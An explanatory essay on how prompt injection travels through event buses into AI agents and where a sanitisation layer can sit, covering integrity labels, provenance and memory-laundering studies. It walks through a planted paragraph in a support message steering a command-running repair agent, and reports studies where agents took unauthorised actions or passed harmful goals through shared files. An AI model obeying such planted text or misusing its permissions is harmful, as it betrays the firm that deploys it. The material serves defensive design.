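# Trust boundaries in event-driven systems that feed shared AI agents

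## Events, shared agents and trust boundaries

The parts of an event-driven system communicate by announcing what has happened. When a customer places an order, for example, a web shop announces it, and the warehouse, the accounts system and the fraud check each act on the announcement. In 2026, several vendors sell AI agents that respond to such announcements with no person present. Much of the text in the announcements comes from strangers, and a language model can treat it as instructions. A sanitisation layer removes, replaces, blocks or withholds such text before an agent reads it. Where to put this layer depends on how events travel and exactly what the layer does.

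### Producers, subscribers and the event bus

An event is a message that one service sends to notify others that something happened, such as a new support ticket or an error in a visitor's browser. The service that sends it is the producer, and the services that receive it are subscribers. The event bus is a shared channel that takes events from producers and delivers them to every subscriber. In its guide to this architecture, Microsoft contrasts this arrangement with a work queue, where each message goes to only one of several workers. Some systems also keep past events in a log, so a subscriber that joins late can read earlier events.

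The producer doesn't need a list of its readers. According to Salesforce's *Event-Driven Software Architecture*, only the meaning of the message connects the two sides. Engineers like this because they can add a reader without changing anything that already works. *Event-driven architecture*, from arc42, gives the example of a shop that adds a fraud check by subscribing it to the existing order events, without changing the order service.

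The same convenience is awkward for security. The team that built a support form years ago probably assumed that a person would read the messages, but a colleague can subscribe an AI agent to them without consulting that team. Microsoft warns that components often see events that weren't meant for them. Its concern is that secrets could leak out, but hostile text can come in the same way. As arc42 notes, subscribers also often publish events of their own, so one message can set off a chain of events.

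Services that belong to different companies usually communicate through webhooks. GitHub's *About webhooks* explains that a customer subscribes to an event once and supplies a web address, and GitHub then sends a request with data about the event to that address whenever the event occurs. The alternative is polling, in which the customer's program repeatedly checks whether anything has changed.

### Agents that start without a person

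An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, send messages or change records to complete a task stated in ordinary language. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person to type, an event-driven agent starts a run on each matching event and follows instructions that an operator saved earlier.

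Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, documents one such product in *Automations*. The product's agents can start in response to any webhook or to events from the code host GitHub, the chat service Slack, the error tracker Sentry or the incident service PagerDuty. Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma, who introduced the product for Cursor, called them "always-on agents". According to Sentry's *Cursor Agent*, a Sentry user can also launch a Cursor agent on an error and send it the issue details and Sentry's automated analysis.

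Anthropic offers something similar in its coding agent, Claude Code, whose scheduled tasks can also start on a GitHub event or a call from another program. In one suggested use, alert triage, a monitoring tool sends the text of an alert, and the agent compares the error with recent code changes and drafts a fix before the on-call engineer looks. The DevOps Agent described in AWS's *Autonomous incident response* automatically opens investigations from support tickets and alarms. If a new incident resembles one already under investigation, typically within the last 20 minutes, the agent sends the new incident's details into the running investigation as a "steering message". Text from one ticket can therefore reach an investigation that a different ticket started.

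These products make it easy to build a shared agent, which has one set of permissions but reads events from several sources or serves several users. For example, a Cursor automation can have several triggers and run under a single service account. It then has the same permissions whether the run began with an engineer's Slack message or an error from an unknown visitor's browser.

### An example firm

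Take an invented firm with four services and three agents on one bus.

| Part of the system | Where its text comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Support form | Anyone on the internet | Publishes each message |
| Error tracker | Any browser | Publishes each error report |
| Code host | Staff, and outsiders who open issues | Publishes issues and code changes |
| Deployment service | Staff only | Publishes each release |
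| Triage agent | Every event on the bus | Publishes tickets |
| Repair agent | Tickets | Runs commands and changes code |
| Reporting agent | Tickets | Sends email |

The code that reports errors runs in visitors' browsers, so the error tracker has to accept reports from machines the firm does not control. This means anyone can send it a fake report.

A customer writes that the export button does nothing. The triage agent connects the complaint with three error reports and publishes a ticket. The repair agent reproduces the fault and changes the code, and the reporting agent emails the product manager. Nobody at the firm has read the customer's message. The triage agent can only write tickets, but it is less harmless than that suggests because the repair agent takes its work from them.

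### Trust boundaries and planted instructions

A trust boundary is a point where data needs a check because it passes from a less privileged party to a more privileged one. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the familiar example of the line between the public internet and a private network, and advises that data crossing such a line may need to be validated or blocked. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), an analysis of open agent systems, marks seven boundaries around an agent, including those between outside content and the agent, between the agent and its tools, and between the agent's stored memory and its future sessions. Cursor warns its customers about the memory boundary because its agents can keep notes from run to run, and untrusted input may leave misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs.

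The firm has one trust boundary at the support form, where a stranger's text enters, and another where the triage agent reads from the bus. The third is at the ticket, where text passes from an agent that can only write tickets to one that can run commands. This boundary is the easiest to overlook because both agents belong to the firm. The ticket also lists the triage agent as its author, so the text's "customer" label may be gone by then.

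Untrusted content is any text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that an AI model will later read as data. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that an attacker could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot through text on a web page, without access to the chatbot. They compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run arbitrary code. Researchers have since steered many deployed agents in similar ways. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the everyday example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a sentence addressed to the model in their CV.

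### Why the model cannot enforce the boundary itself

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs built SQL queries by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed into a form, so a visitor who typed SQL could change the query. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the query first and the database then inserts the visitor's text as a value that it never parses as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this solution does not work for prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no grammar of that kind, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

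The model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers put tags around the segments to mark their source, such as a user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine which role a model assigns to text. They trained classifiers on a model's internal states, using identical text inside different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then gave the model text in the style of one role under the tag of another, the classifiers mostly identified the role that matched the style. A model may therefore treat a ticket that reads like an operator's order as if it came from the operator, even when the ticket is tagged otherwise.

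Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the difficulty as a theorem. Suppose a judge sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from the trusted instructions or from outside, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any judge can reach is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

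where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98 the best possible judge still errs once in a hundred times, and an attacker can go looking for that one case. For single words the overlap is certain, since a word like "write" starts out as the same vector whoever typed it. For the richer representations deeper in the model, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. That makes the result somewhat weaker than the word "impossible" in their abstract suggests, although the measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption look reasonable.

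The theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate pipelines, or systems where software outside the model decides which tools may run. Some early evidence supports separating the text. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports that, without dedicated security training, models that took the system's instructions and the user's input in parallel streams resisted injection better than the same models trained on the same data in one stream. The models had 4 and 7 billion parameters, so the result is so far only weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial agents.

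Labels remain the practical measure in the meantime, and Anthropic uses one. When another program starts a Claude Code task and sends text along, the text arrives in a wrapper that marks it as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it unless the task's saved prompt says to. For alert triage, the saved prompt has to say so at least in part, because the agent is there to act on the alert. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) makes the general point that retrieved text is useful only if it influences the agent, so influence alone cannot reveal an attack. A good bug report, for example, contains instructions for reproducing the bug, and the repair agent ought to follow them.

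*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and enforce limits in the software around it. It also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Although this is unproven, the burden of proof now seems to lie with anyone who relies on the model alone to enforce the boundary.

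### The confused deputy

The damage from a planted instruction depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 essay that gave the confused deputy problem its name, describes an earlier case involving a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers had let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it wrote the output to that file, and the billing records were lost.

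Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and could not specify which one a particular write relied on. A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that someone induces to use them on that person's behalf. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, since the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users had legitimate business in that directory. The engineers then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user who asks for output then has to supply that right, which he can do only if he has it.

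The repair agent is a deputy like the compiler, but it acts on input from far more parties. Strangers cannot run commands on the firm's machines, but the repair agent can, and it works from text that strangers helped to write. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but, in his view, cannot fully repair a language model. He therefore advises limiting the harm, and he passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under a strict reading, the repair agent would lose command-line access whenever it opened a ticket containing a customer's words. A large share of the firm's tickets contain them, which is why cleaning the text first looks so attractive.

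### Four things that "sanitising" can mean

People use the word for operations that have little in common. Suppose a support message describes a broken export button and also contains a paragraph addressed to any agent that reads it.

The oldest sense is stripping or encoding characters. A website that displays customers' comments converts angle brackets into harmless codes, so that a browser shows them instead of treating them as markup. This works because particular characters open a command in the browser's language, but an English sentence has no such characters to remove. Stripping still has some use with agents. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to a human reader of a web page could steer the model, and a filter can delete such hidden text, though it would leave the paragraph in the support message intact.

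A detector tries to recognise the hostile paragraph and then cuts it or blocks the whole message. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) calls this content scanning and counts it as one of two dominant families of defence. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. Jarmak adds that an attack can be spread over several items. On a bus, the triage agent may combine a support message and an error report in one ticket after each has passed the scanner separately. Detectors can also flag harmless messages, such as a developer's report of an injection flaw that quotes suspicious text.

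Field abstraction replaces the parts of a record that an outsider could write with a neutral placeholder. The repair agent would still see when the message arrived, which account sent it and which category the customer picked from a menu, but not the description. Rewording the attack wouldn't help an attacker, because the placeholder replaces the text whatever it says. However, the description may have been the only clue to the fault. Someone also has to know which fields outsiders can write, which isn't always obvious. For example, the browser version in an error report looks like machine data, but it comes from the visitor's machine and can contain anything.

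Microsoft's guide mentions a design that resembles field abstraction, in which an event carries only a couple of identifiers and the subscriber looks up the rest. This design protects an agent only if the agent cannot do the lookup. If it can, the customer's words reach it through the lookup, which bypasses any filter on the bus.

The remaining sense is withholding content because of its origin. For example, Cursor's triggers for pull requests, which are proposed code changes, do not run when the proposal comes from a fork, a separate copy of the repository, because Cursor considers it unsafe to run external code with the repository's permissions. The triggers do run once the change has been merged, or if someone pushes the branch to the main repository, so in both cases someone with access to the repository has to act before an outsider's change reaches the agent. *Agentic AI Defense* describes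 a less strict version, in which the agent may read untrusted text but the system does not let that text trigger sensitive actions such as sending mail.

Rules about origin can be applied without judging what the text says, but they require reliable provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what has handled it since. If the repair agent had a rule withholding all text that originated in the support form, the rule would not stop the hostile paragraph if it arrived in a ticket whose recorded source was the triage agent.

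## How untrusted text gains trust as it moves between services

A stranger's text reaching an agent under a colleague's name is one case of a problem that computer scientists studied in the 1970s. Their answer fits an event bus with agents on it quite well, but it depends on knowing where each piece of text came from, and a firm can lose track of that in many ordinary ways.

### Labels on a graph

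In a directed graph of the system, each service, agent and data store is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever the second reads something that the first wrote. Every item sent along an arrow, such as an event, a ticket or a saved note, can carry an integrity label, a machine-readable mark of how far the firm trusts the item's origin. The example firm needs only two labels: *outsider*, for text that a stranger could have written, and *staff*, which ranks higher.

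When an agent makes one item out of several, the new item needs a label too. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, arranged labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a definite combination. For secrecy, a report that draws on a secret file and a public one is secret. For integrity the low label wins: an output is no more trusted than the least trusted input that shaped it. If $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are those inputs and $L$ gives the label of an item, then

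$$L(\text{output}) \le \min\{L(x_1), \ldots, L(x_n)\}.$$

If every point in the graph follows this rule, a label can fall along a path but can rise only through endorsement, which is a deliberate decision by a person or a rule to raise it. Without endorsement, a stranger's text still counts as outsider text after ten services have handled it. For example, an engineer could endorse a ticket after reading it and confirming the fault.

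Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the same decade, covers programs as well as data. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe its low-water-mark policy, under which a program that reads an item drops to the lower of its own integrity level and the item's. Anything the program then modifies drops in the same way. The policy suits language models because a stranger's message stays in the model's context and can affect whatever it writes next.

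Biba also described a ring policy, in which levels stay fixed and a program may read anything. It relies on programs to process their inputs correctly and to produce output worthy of their own level. A firm that gives an agent a service account and lets it read the whole bus has in effect chosen the ring policy. That may be reasonable for a payroll program that accepts only numbers in a fixed format, but an agent open to prompt injection can't be relied on to process its inputs correctly.

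### The support message in two hops

The stranger's message about the export button, described earlier, contains a planted paragraph. The triage agent copies the substance of the message into a ticket, and the repair agent picks up the ticket.

| What a subscriber receives | Author on record | Label if the firm goes by the author | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support message | Anonymous customer | Outsider | Outsider |
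| Ticket | Triage agent | Staff | Outsider |
| Code change | Repair agent | Staff | Outsider |
| Release notice | Deployment service | Staff | Outsider |

The text passes from the form to the triage agent and then to the repair agent, which receives it as an internal ticket from the triage agent. Nobody forged anything or broke into an account. The text's trust label rose because the triage agent replaced the customer as its author, and no person or rule decided that it should. If an operator had told the repair agent to ignore customers and take work only from internal tickets, the agent would follow that instruction exactly and still accept this ticket.

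The bottom rows show a less obvious consequence. The deployment service was originally a source that only staff could write to. That stops being true once the repair agent changes code in response to tickets, even though nobody has changed the deployment service itself.

The rule has a drawback that the firm would notice quickly. The triage agent reads every event on the bus, so under the low-water-mark policy its label drops to outsider when it reads its first support message and stays there. All its later tickets carry the outsider label, even those about faults that only engineers reported.

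In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act on stored memories. Giving every memory the label of the least trusted source anywhere in the conversation behind it stopped nearly all the useful work and made the agents barely safer. With this blanket label, seven models took a forbidden action in 5.1% of cases and the permitted action in 5.1% of the cases that called for it. With the correct label on each memory, the figures were 5.8% and 53.9%.

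The remedy is to apply the rule to each claim that an action relies on, such as a recipient or an account number, as Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. Each claim gets the authority of the least trusted source that supports it, whatever else the same memory contains. To find which source supports a claim, they use explicit pointers where they exist and otherwise match the details of the action against stored records. If several sources could support the claim, they keep them all and use the lowest label. This seems the right default, though vague records would bring back many of the drawbacks of the blanket label.

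### What an event records about its origin

The triage agent's ticket loses its label partly because the agent republishes the text under its own name. The CloudEvents specification, a vendor-neutral format for event data, distinguishes an intermediary, which forwards an event, from a consumer, which acts on an event and may cause new ones. When an intermediary forwards the support message, it is still the same event from the same source. The triage agent is a consumer, so its ticket is a new event with a new identifier and source, and no standard attribute points back to the events that led to it.

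No standard CloudEvents attribute identifies who wrote the text in an event's data section. Every event must have an identifier, a source, a type and the version of the specification. It can also have a time, a subject and two descriptions of the data's format. The subject is the thing the event concerns, such as a newly stored file. The source identifies the context in which the event happened, and the producer chooses its value, which could be the web address of a code repository. If the chief engineer and a stranger each open an issue there, the two events can have the same source and type.

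The format allows extensions, so the firm could add an integrity label as an attribute. A router can read attributes without opening the data, so the bus could use the label to keep outsider events away from the repair agent. However, a subscriber that does not support an optional attribute silently ignores it, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that intermediaries forward such attributes. A single label also covers the whole event, so a ticket that contains an engineer's diagnosis and a customer's complaint would get one label for both, unless the firm also invented a notation for individual fields.

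The Auth Context extension, which Thomas Bouldin proposed, comes closer. It records the principal (the account or service) that authorised the change behind an event. This could be the stranger's account when a stranger opens an issue. But it would be the triage agent's account for the ticket, and the employee's account when an employee pastes a customer's email into an issue. The draft text for CloudEvents lets the record hold enough detail for a subscriber to obtain credentials and act as the original principal. That could help an agent drop its privileges to the sender's, as in the rule David C passes on, provided the sender also wrote the text.

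CloudEvents is mainly meant to let different systems exchange events, so it would be unfair to call any of this a defect in it. The *CloudEvents self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, states that CloudEvents "is not a security provider". The Dutch government's profile of the standard, which Logius publishes, notes that there are no requirements for how consumers should interpret what they receive. The specification's security advice is mainly about preventing leaks. It recommends keeping sensitive information out of the attributes, encrypting the data and securing the connection. A firm that wants to know who wrote the text has to arrange that separately.

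Tracing tools record how work moves through a system, so an investigator might later use a trace to follow the stranger's message to the repair agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for CloudEvents Spans* lists what these tools should record when a program creates or processes an event. The list consists of the event's own attributes, so it adds no information about who wrote the message.

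### What a signature proves

Authenticating the sender is a common way to address doubts about a message's origin. Services that receive webhooks often do this with a shared secret key $k$. The sender computes a short code $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$ from the key and the message $m$, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the codes match, someone who holds the key sent the message and nobody has altered it since. Digital signatures give a similar assurance with a private and a public key.

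Cryptographers call the second half of this assurance integrity, meaning that the message has not changed since the sender signed it. Biba uses the same word for how far anyone should trust the content in the first place. The stranger's paragraph passes the cryptographic test at both hops, because the support form did publish it and the triage agent did publish the ticket. A signature on the ticket may even make matters worse, since it is good evidence that the ticket came from inside the firm, and an operator may trust the contents on that basis alone.

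Xu and colleagues use labels that distinguish the sender of an output from the source of its data. One of their six levels is for trusted tools, but it covers only the authenticated envelope, meaning the verified fact that a particular tool sent the output. If the tool read outside data, everything downstream inherits that data's label.

For staff, the firm could sign the text itself at the moment of writing. An engineer's comment would then carry the engineer's signature wherever it went, and the firm could treat all unsigned text as coming from outsiders, who would need no keys. This works as long as every agent quotes the comment word for word. However, the triage agent's job is to paraphrase, and the original signature can't verify the paraphrased text.

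Labels still can't be trusted without authentication, because an attacker could send the bus an event that already carries the staff label.

### Summaries that drop the source

Researchers have studied paraphrase most closely in agent memory, where a model condenses past conversations into short notes. In 2026 they gave the resulting failure at least four names, including "authority collapse" and "memory laundering". A ticket is a similar summary, though the experiments did not use tickets.

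Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, such as where the user lives, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came only from a tool, a third party or the assistant. They then ran seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems, on each of seven recent models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes recorded a claim with more authority than its source allowed. In the remaining combination, the notes left out every claim that the user had not stated.

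On average, 17.8% of unauthorised claims gained authority in this way. The rate was this low because the models left 74% of the claims out of their notes, but about two thirds of the claims they kept were no longer marked with their source. When the researchers instructed a model to keep a particular claim, the share that gained authority rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who had said it and whether anyone had endorsed it reduced the share to 9.9%, so careful prompting helps a good deal but does not solve the problem.

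Zhan and colleagues next gave models a note without its source and a task that depended on it. The models took the action in 50.3% of the cases where the source did not permit it and in 49.4% of the cases where the user had authorised it. The notes were identical in both cases, so the models could not tell the cases apart. Naming the source in the note's text reduced the unauthorised rate only to 40.5%, so beginning a ticket with "a customer reports" is a weak safeguard. Correct machine-readable labels were far more effective (see the 5.8% figure above).

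Summarizing untrusted text can also hide an attack from detectors. Xu and colleagues describe a web page with an instruction for agents to resume a certain workflow in future, which a model then records as the user's own established workflow. The note lacks the obvious signs of an attack, so it looks like an ordinary preference to a scanner that reads only the note. In cases they derived from AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, between 96% and 100% of notes presented outside content as the user's history or something of similar authority. That figure is probably too high for a careful system built on a current model, because their note-writing models were small and rather old, and this version of the prompt did not include an instruction to track sources.

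### Text that waits in storage

So far the stranger's text has moved through the firm within minutes. It can also sit in a database, a log or an agent's notes until something retrieves it, perhaps after everyone has forgotten the original message.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this persistence. An old ticket has an effect only if an agent retrieves it while searching for something similar, whereas a note in the agent's long-term memory can enter every later run, whatever the task. The firm should worry more about such notes, though it probably has far more tickets.

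Tests that look at one interaction at a time can also miss delayed attacks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studied attacks in which one interaction stores hostile content and a later, possibly harmless, request activates it. Models on which single-interaction attacks rarely succeeded were still vulnerable to delayed ones. Reusable skills, the saved procedures that an agent applies to new tasks, were more vulnerable overall than conversation history or ordinary memory.

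An event log can also expose an agent to messages that were stored before a filter was installed. Suppose the firm installs a filter at the support form in March and connects a new agent in June. If the agent starts by reading the year's events from the log, it receives January's messages unfiltered.

Stored labels can also become wrong without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests how well models track changing permissions. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record, which cannot grant permissions, lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and a second model, which sees only the memory, orders them.

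Across the tests, the memory wrongly permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When it did, the second model acted on the request in 99.0% of trials, as one would expect of a model that follows its records.

How the model updated the memory mattered most. When it wrote structured records from the full history at once, unauthorised actions averaged 0.8%. When it saw only its previous memory and the latest batch of messages, they averaged 27.7%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third batch reduced the average to 4.3%, but the benefit could vanish quickly. In a small follow-up test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Agents on an event bus are prone to this problem because events reach them one at a time, and an agent that keeps running notes will tend to update them using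 only its previous notes and the latest events.

### Branches and loops

A bus delivers each event to every subscriber, so a label has to survive on many paths at once. Brodt and colleagues describe the attacker's gain as a move from one compromised system per injection to many. If each of ten independent paths keeps the label 95% of the time, the chance that all ten keep it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Real paths are not independent, since two agents built on the same model may fail on the same text, but a high average is still weak assurance for a defender who needs every path to keep the label.

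Two branches can also reach the same agent. The reporting agent emails the product manager about the stranger's complaint, and the manager opens an issue on the code host. The triage agent now has a support message and a staff issue that agree, and it may count them as two independent reports although both come from the stranger. Here a person removed the label, and the firm could easily mistake the manager's issue for an endorsement even if the manager checked nothing.

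In the example firm the paths also form a loop. The repair agent changes the code, the code host publishes the change, and the triage agent reads about it and may open another ticket. If every label stays intact, repeating the loop does not raise the text's trust level, because taking the minimum again cannot increase it. But if one arrow in the loop drops the label, the stranger's text returns to the triage agent as the work of a trusted colleague, and every later pass starts with that higher trust. An engineer who inspects only the support form would miss the fault, because the label is lost later in the loop.

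All this assumes that the firm's graph includes every connection. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Men and colleagues in which agents with harmful goals could store those goals in memory for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. A graph copied from the architecture diagram will probably leave out shared files.

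### Memory that several users share

When a shared agent keeps one memory for all its users, information can pass between people who may never have heard of each other. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied the case where all the users are honest. For example, one user of a hospital database asks the agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. A later user asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, and gets the count for the past 12 months.

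The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could complete correctly without the contamination. Each convention changed the meaning of a term, a calculation (such as rounding costs), or a procedure. In one case, a user agreed that the agent should skip messages with links when counting activity, and the agent then skipped them for a colleague who wanted every message counted. Across two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace, the stored exchange spoiled between 57% and 71% of the later runs. Because the researchers chose tasks related to the conventions, these rates don't estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office, but they do show that the agent readily applied one person's conventions to other people.

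The least-trusted-input rule does not catch this error, because both users are staff and the stored note is correctly labeled as staff. The answer is still wrong because the note has lost its scope, meaning the people and tasks for which it was valid.

When the users belong to different tenants, meaning separate customers of one service, even the label depends on who is asking. A note from tenant A is internal text for A and outsider text for B. A single ranking cannot express this, but a lattice can, because its labels need not form one ladder. Let the label of an item be the set of parties who trust its origin. The combination of several items is then the intersection of their sets,

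$$L(\text{output}) \subseteq L(x_1) \cap \cdots \cap L(x_n),$$

and if A alone trusts one note and B alone trusts another, nobody has grounds to trust a summary of the two.

Private information can travel along the same paths. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns methods from one member's crystallography experiments and saves them to a shared playbook. When another member asks what the group is doing, the agent may reveal the first member's unpublished work.

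Yang and colleagues also tried cleaning the exchanges before the agent stored them. A model rewrote each exchange to keep the reusable content and remove personal conventions, and stored nothing if it could not separate the two. In the Slack workspace, where the shared state consisted of conversation, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. In the hospital databases it fell less, from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The memories there included the code that had answered the earlier question, and the model removed the sentence about "last year" but left the query that applied it. In one of the databases, almost all the failures were confident wrong answers, so the later user would have had no sign of an error.

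## Possible positions for a sanitisation layer, compared by design

The cleaner in the hospital experiment deleted a sentence but left a query that had the same effect. A sanitisation layer's position determines what it can inspect and what information it has about the reader. The example firm has six possible positions, counting the action check, which controls the agent's actions without changing the text.

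| Position | What passes through it | What it knows about the reader | Who loses the text it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing service | That service's own messages | Nothing | Every reader |
| Gateway | Events that arrive from outside | Nothing | Every reader |
| Event bus | Everything published, including tickets | At most its name | Every subscriber |
| Where an agent reads | Whatever that agent reads | Its task and permissions | That agent |
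| Between agents | Whatever one agent hands to another | The task and permissions of both | The receiving agent |
| Action check | Proposed actions | Its permissions, sometimes its task | Nobody |

### Cleaning at the source or the gateway

The team behind the support form knows its data better than anyone downstream. It knows that the category comes from a menu and that a stranger types the description, so it can label the description or replace it with a placeholder without guessing. This makes the producing service a good place to attach integrity labels, even if the firm sanitises the data elsewhere.

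The producer is a poor place to delete anything. If the support form drops the description, the triage agent can't connect the complaint with the error reports, and the support staff can't answer the customer. Each producer also covers only its own messages, and the firm probably can't change the code of an error tracker it rents from another company. One advantage is that a mistake in one filter doesn't affect the others, so if the error tracker's filter misses a field, the support form's filter still works. But the firm then has several filters to keep up to date, and perhaps nobody compares them.

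A gateway receives every outside event before it reaches the bus, so the firm can install one filter there without changing the producers. The gateway can also verify signatures and reject malformed messages. But when an employee pastes a customer's email into an issue, the gateway treats the text as written by staff. Text also bypasses the gateway entirely when an agent opens a web page or looks up the full record behind an event.

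If the gateway's filter fails, the firm has to choose between holding every event and letting every event in unchecked. Security designers usually prefer mechanisms that deny access by default, because people notice a wrongful refusal quickly and may never notice a wrongful admission. But if the gateway carries all of the firm's support messages and error reports, the firm will face strong pressure to let events through unchecked.

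### PHP's magic quotes

PHP once cleaned all incoming data in this way. According to the PHP manual's page *What are Magic Quotes*, the feature was on by default and put a backslash before every single quote, double quote, backslash and null character in data sent by a browser. This was meant to prevent SQL injection, in which a quotation mark in a visitor's text can end a value early. The backslash made the database treat the mark as ordinary text.

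The backslashes helped only if the text was going to a database, and not every database used backslashes to escape quotes. An alternative setting doubled each single quote instead and left other characters unchanged. When a site emailed the contents of a form, the surname O'Brien arrived with a backslash in it. On a web page, the backslashes gave little protection because they didn't escape the angle brackets that begin HTML tags.

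The feature also didn't cover text read back from a database or a file, which fell under a separate setting that was off by default. A visitor's text could therefore enter the database safely, come out later without its backslashes, and break the next query that a program built from it.

Programs could not switch off the escaping of browser data at runtime. The consultancy thePHP.cc explains that a careful programmer had to check whether the feature was on and undo any escaping it had done before escaping the text for its real destination. The central layer thus made correct programs harder to write.

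PHP's magic quotes feature was also hard to remove. Olson (2008) wrote in *Request for Comments*, the proposal to retire it, that everyone in the discussion agreed it was not the best solution to any problem. Some people used it anyway, and others had left it on. The main worry was that a protection on by default in version 5.2 would suddenly be off in 5.3. PHP deprecated the feature in 5.3.0 and removed it in 5.4.0, and the PHP Manual's *Magic Quotes* page advises programmers to escape data "at runtime, as needed". A firm that filters everything at its gateway should expect the same dependence, since people who build agents behind the filter will assume that someone else has dealt with the problem.

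Web developers learned that text can be made safe only for a particular use. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide to stopping attackers from planting code in web pages, lists central input filters among the approaches to avoid. The right encoding depends on whether a visitor's text will end up between HTML tags or inside a script, which a central filter can't determine. The wrong encoding can break the page or leave it open to attack. OWASP therefore recommends encoding text as close as possible to the point where the page displays it. It acknowledges that a central filter can work for very specific applications, such as one that accepts only letters and digits in everything it will display. By the same reasoning, the firm's gateway could safely reject any category that isn't one of the eight on the menu.

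The lesson applies only partly to agents. The stranger's message is much less dangerous to an agent that can only write tickets than to one that runs commands, so a filter needs information about the agent that will read the message. But no encoding can guarantee that a language model will not misread the message, for the reasons David C gives, whereas a web programmer who knows the destination can choose an encoding that the browser will not misread. A filter close to the agent therefore has more information to work with but can still be wrong.

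### The bus and the end-to-end argument

The event bus carries the triage agent's tickets as well as the original messages, so a filter there can check text again after an agent has processed it. However, the filter also serves every subscriber, including those added later. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) warned in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that designers often specify a communication system before they know its applications, and are tempted to help by building in more than they should.

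"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" argues that some functions can be complete and correct only if they use knowledge held by the applications at the two ends. The communication system can't provide such a function alone, though a partial version may improve performance. The paper's main example is copying a file between computers. The network can check every packet, but a disk fault or a program error can also damage the file. The receiving program therefore has to read back the stored copy, compute its checksum and return the result to the sending computer, which compares it with the original's checksum. With that test in place, the network's own checks affect only how often the transfer must be repeated.

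A network at MIT checked each packet on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed transmission was reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its own memory. The hop-by-hop checks could not detect this, and the fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings. The triage agent is in the same position as that gateway. If a ticket is changed inside the agent, it can still pass every check between services.

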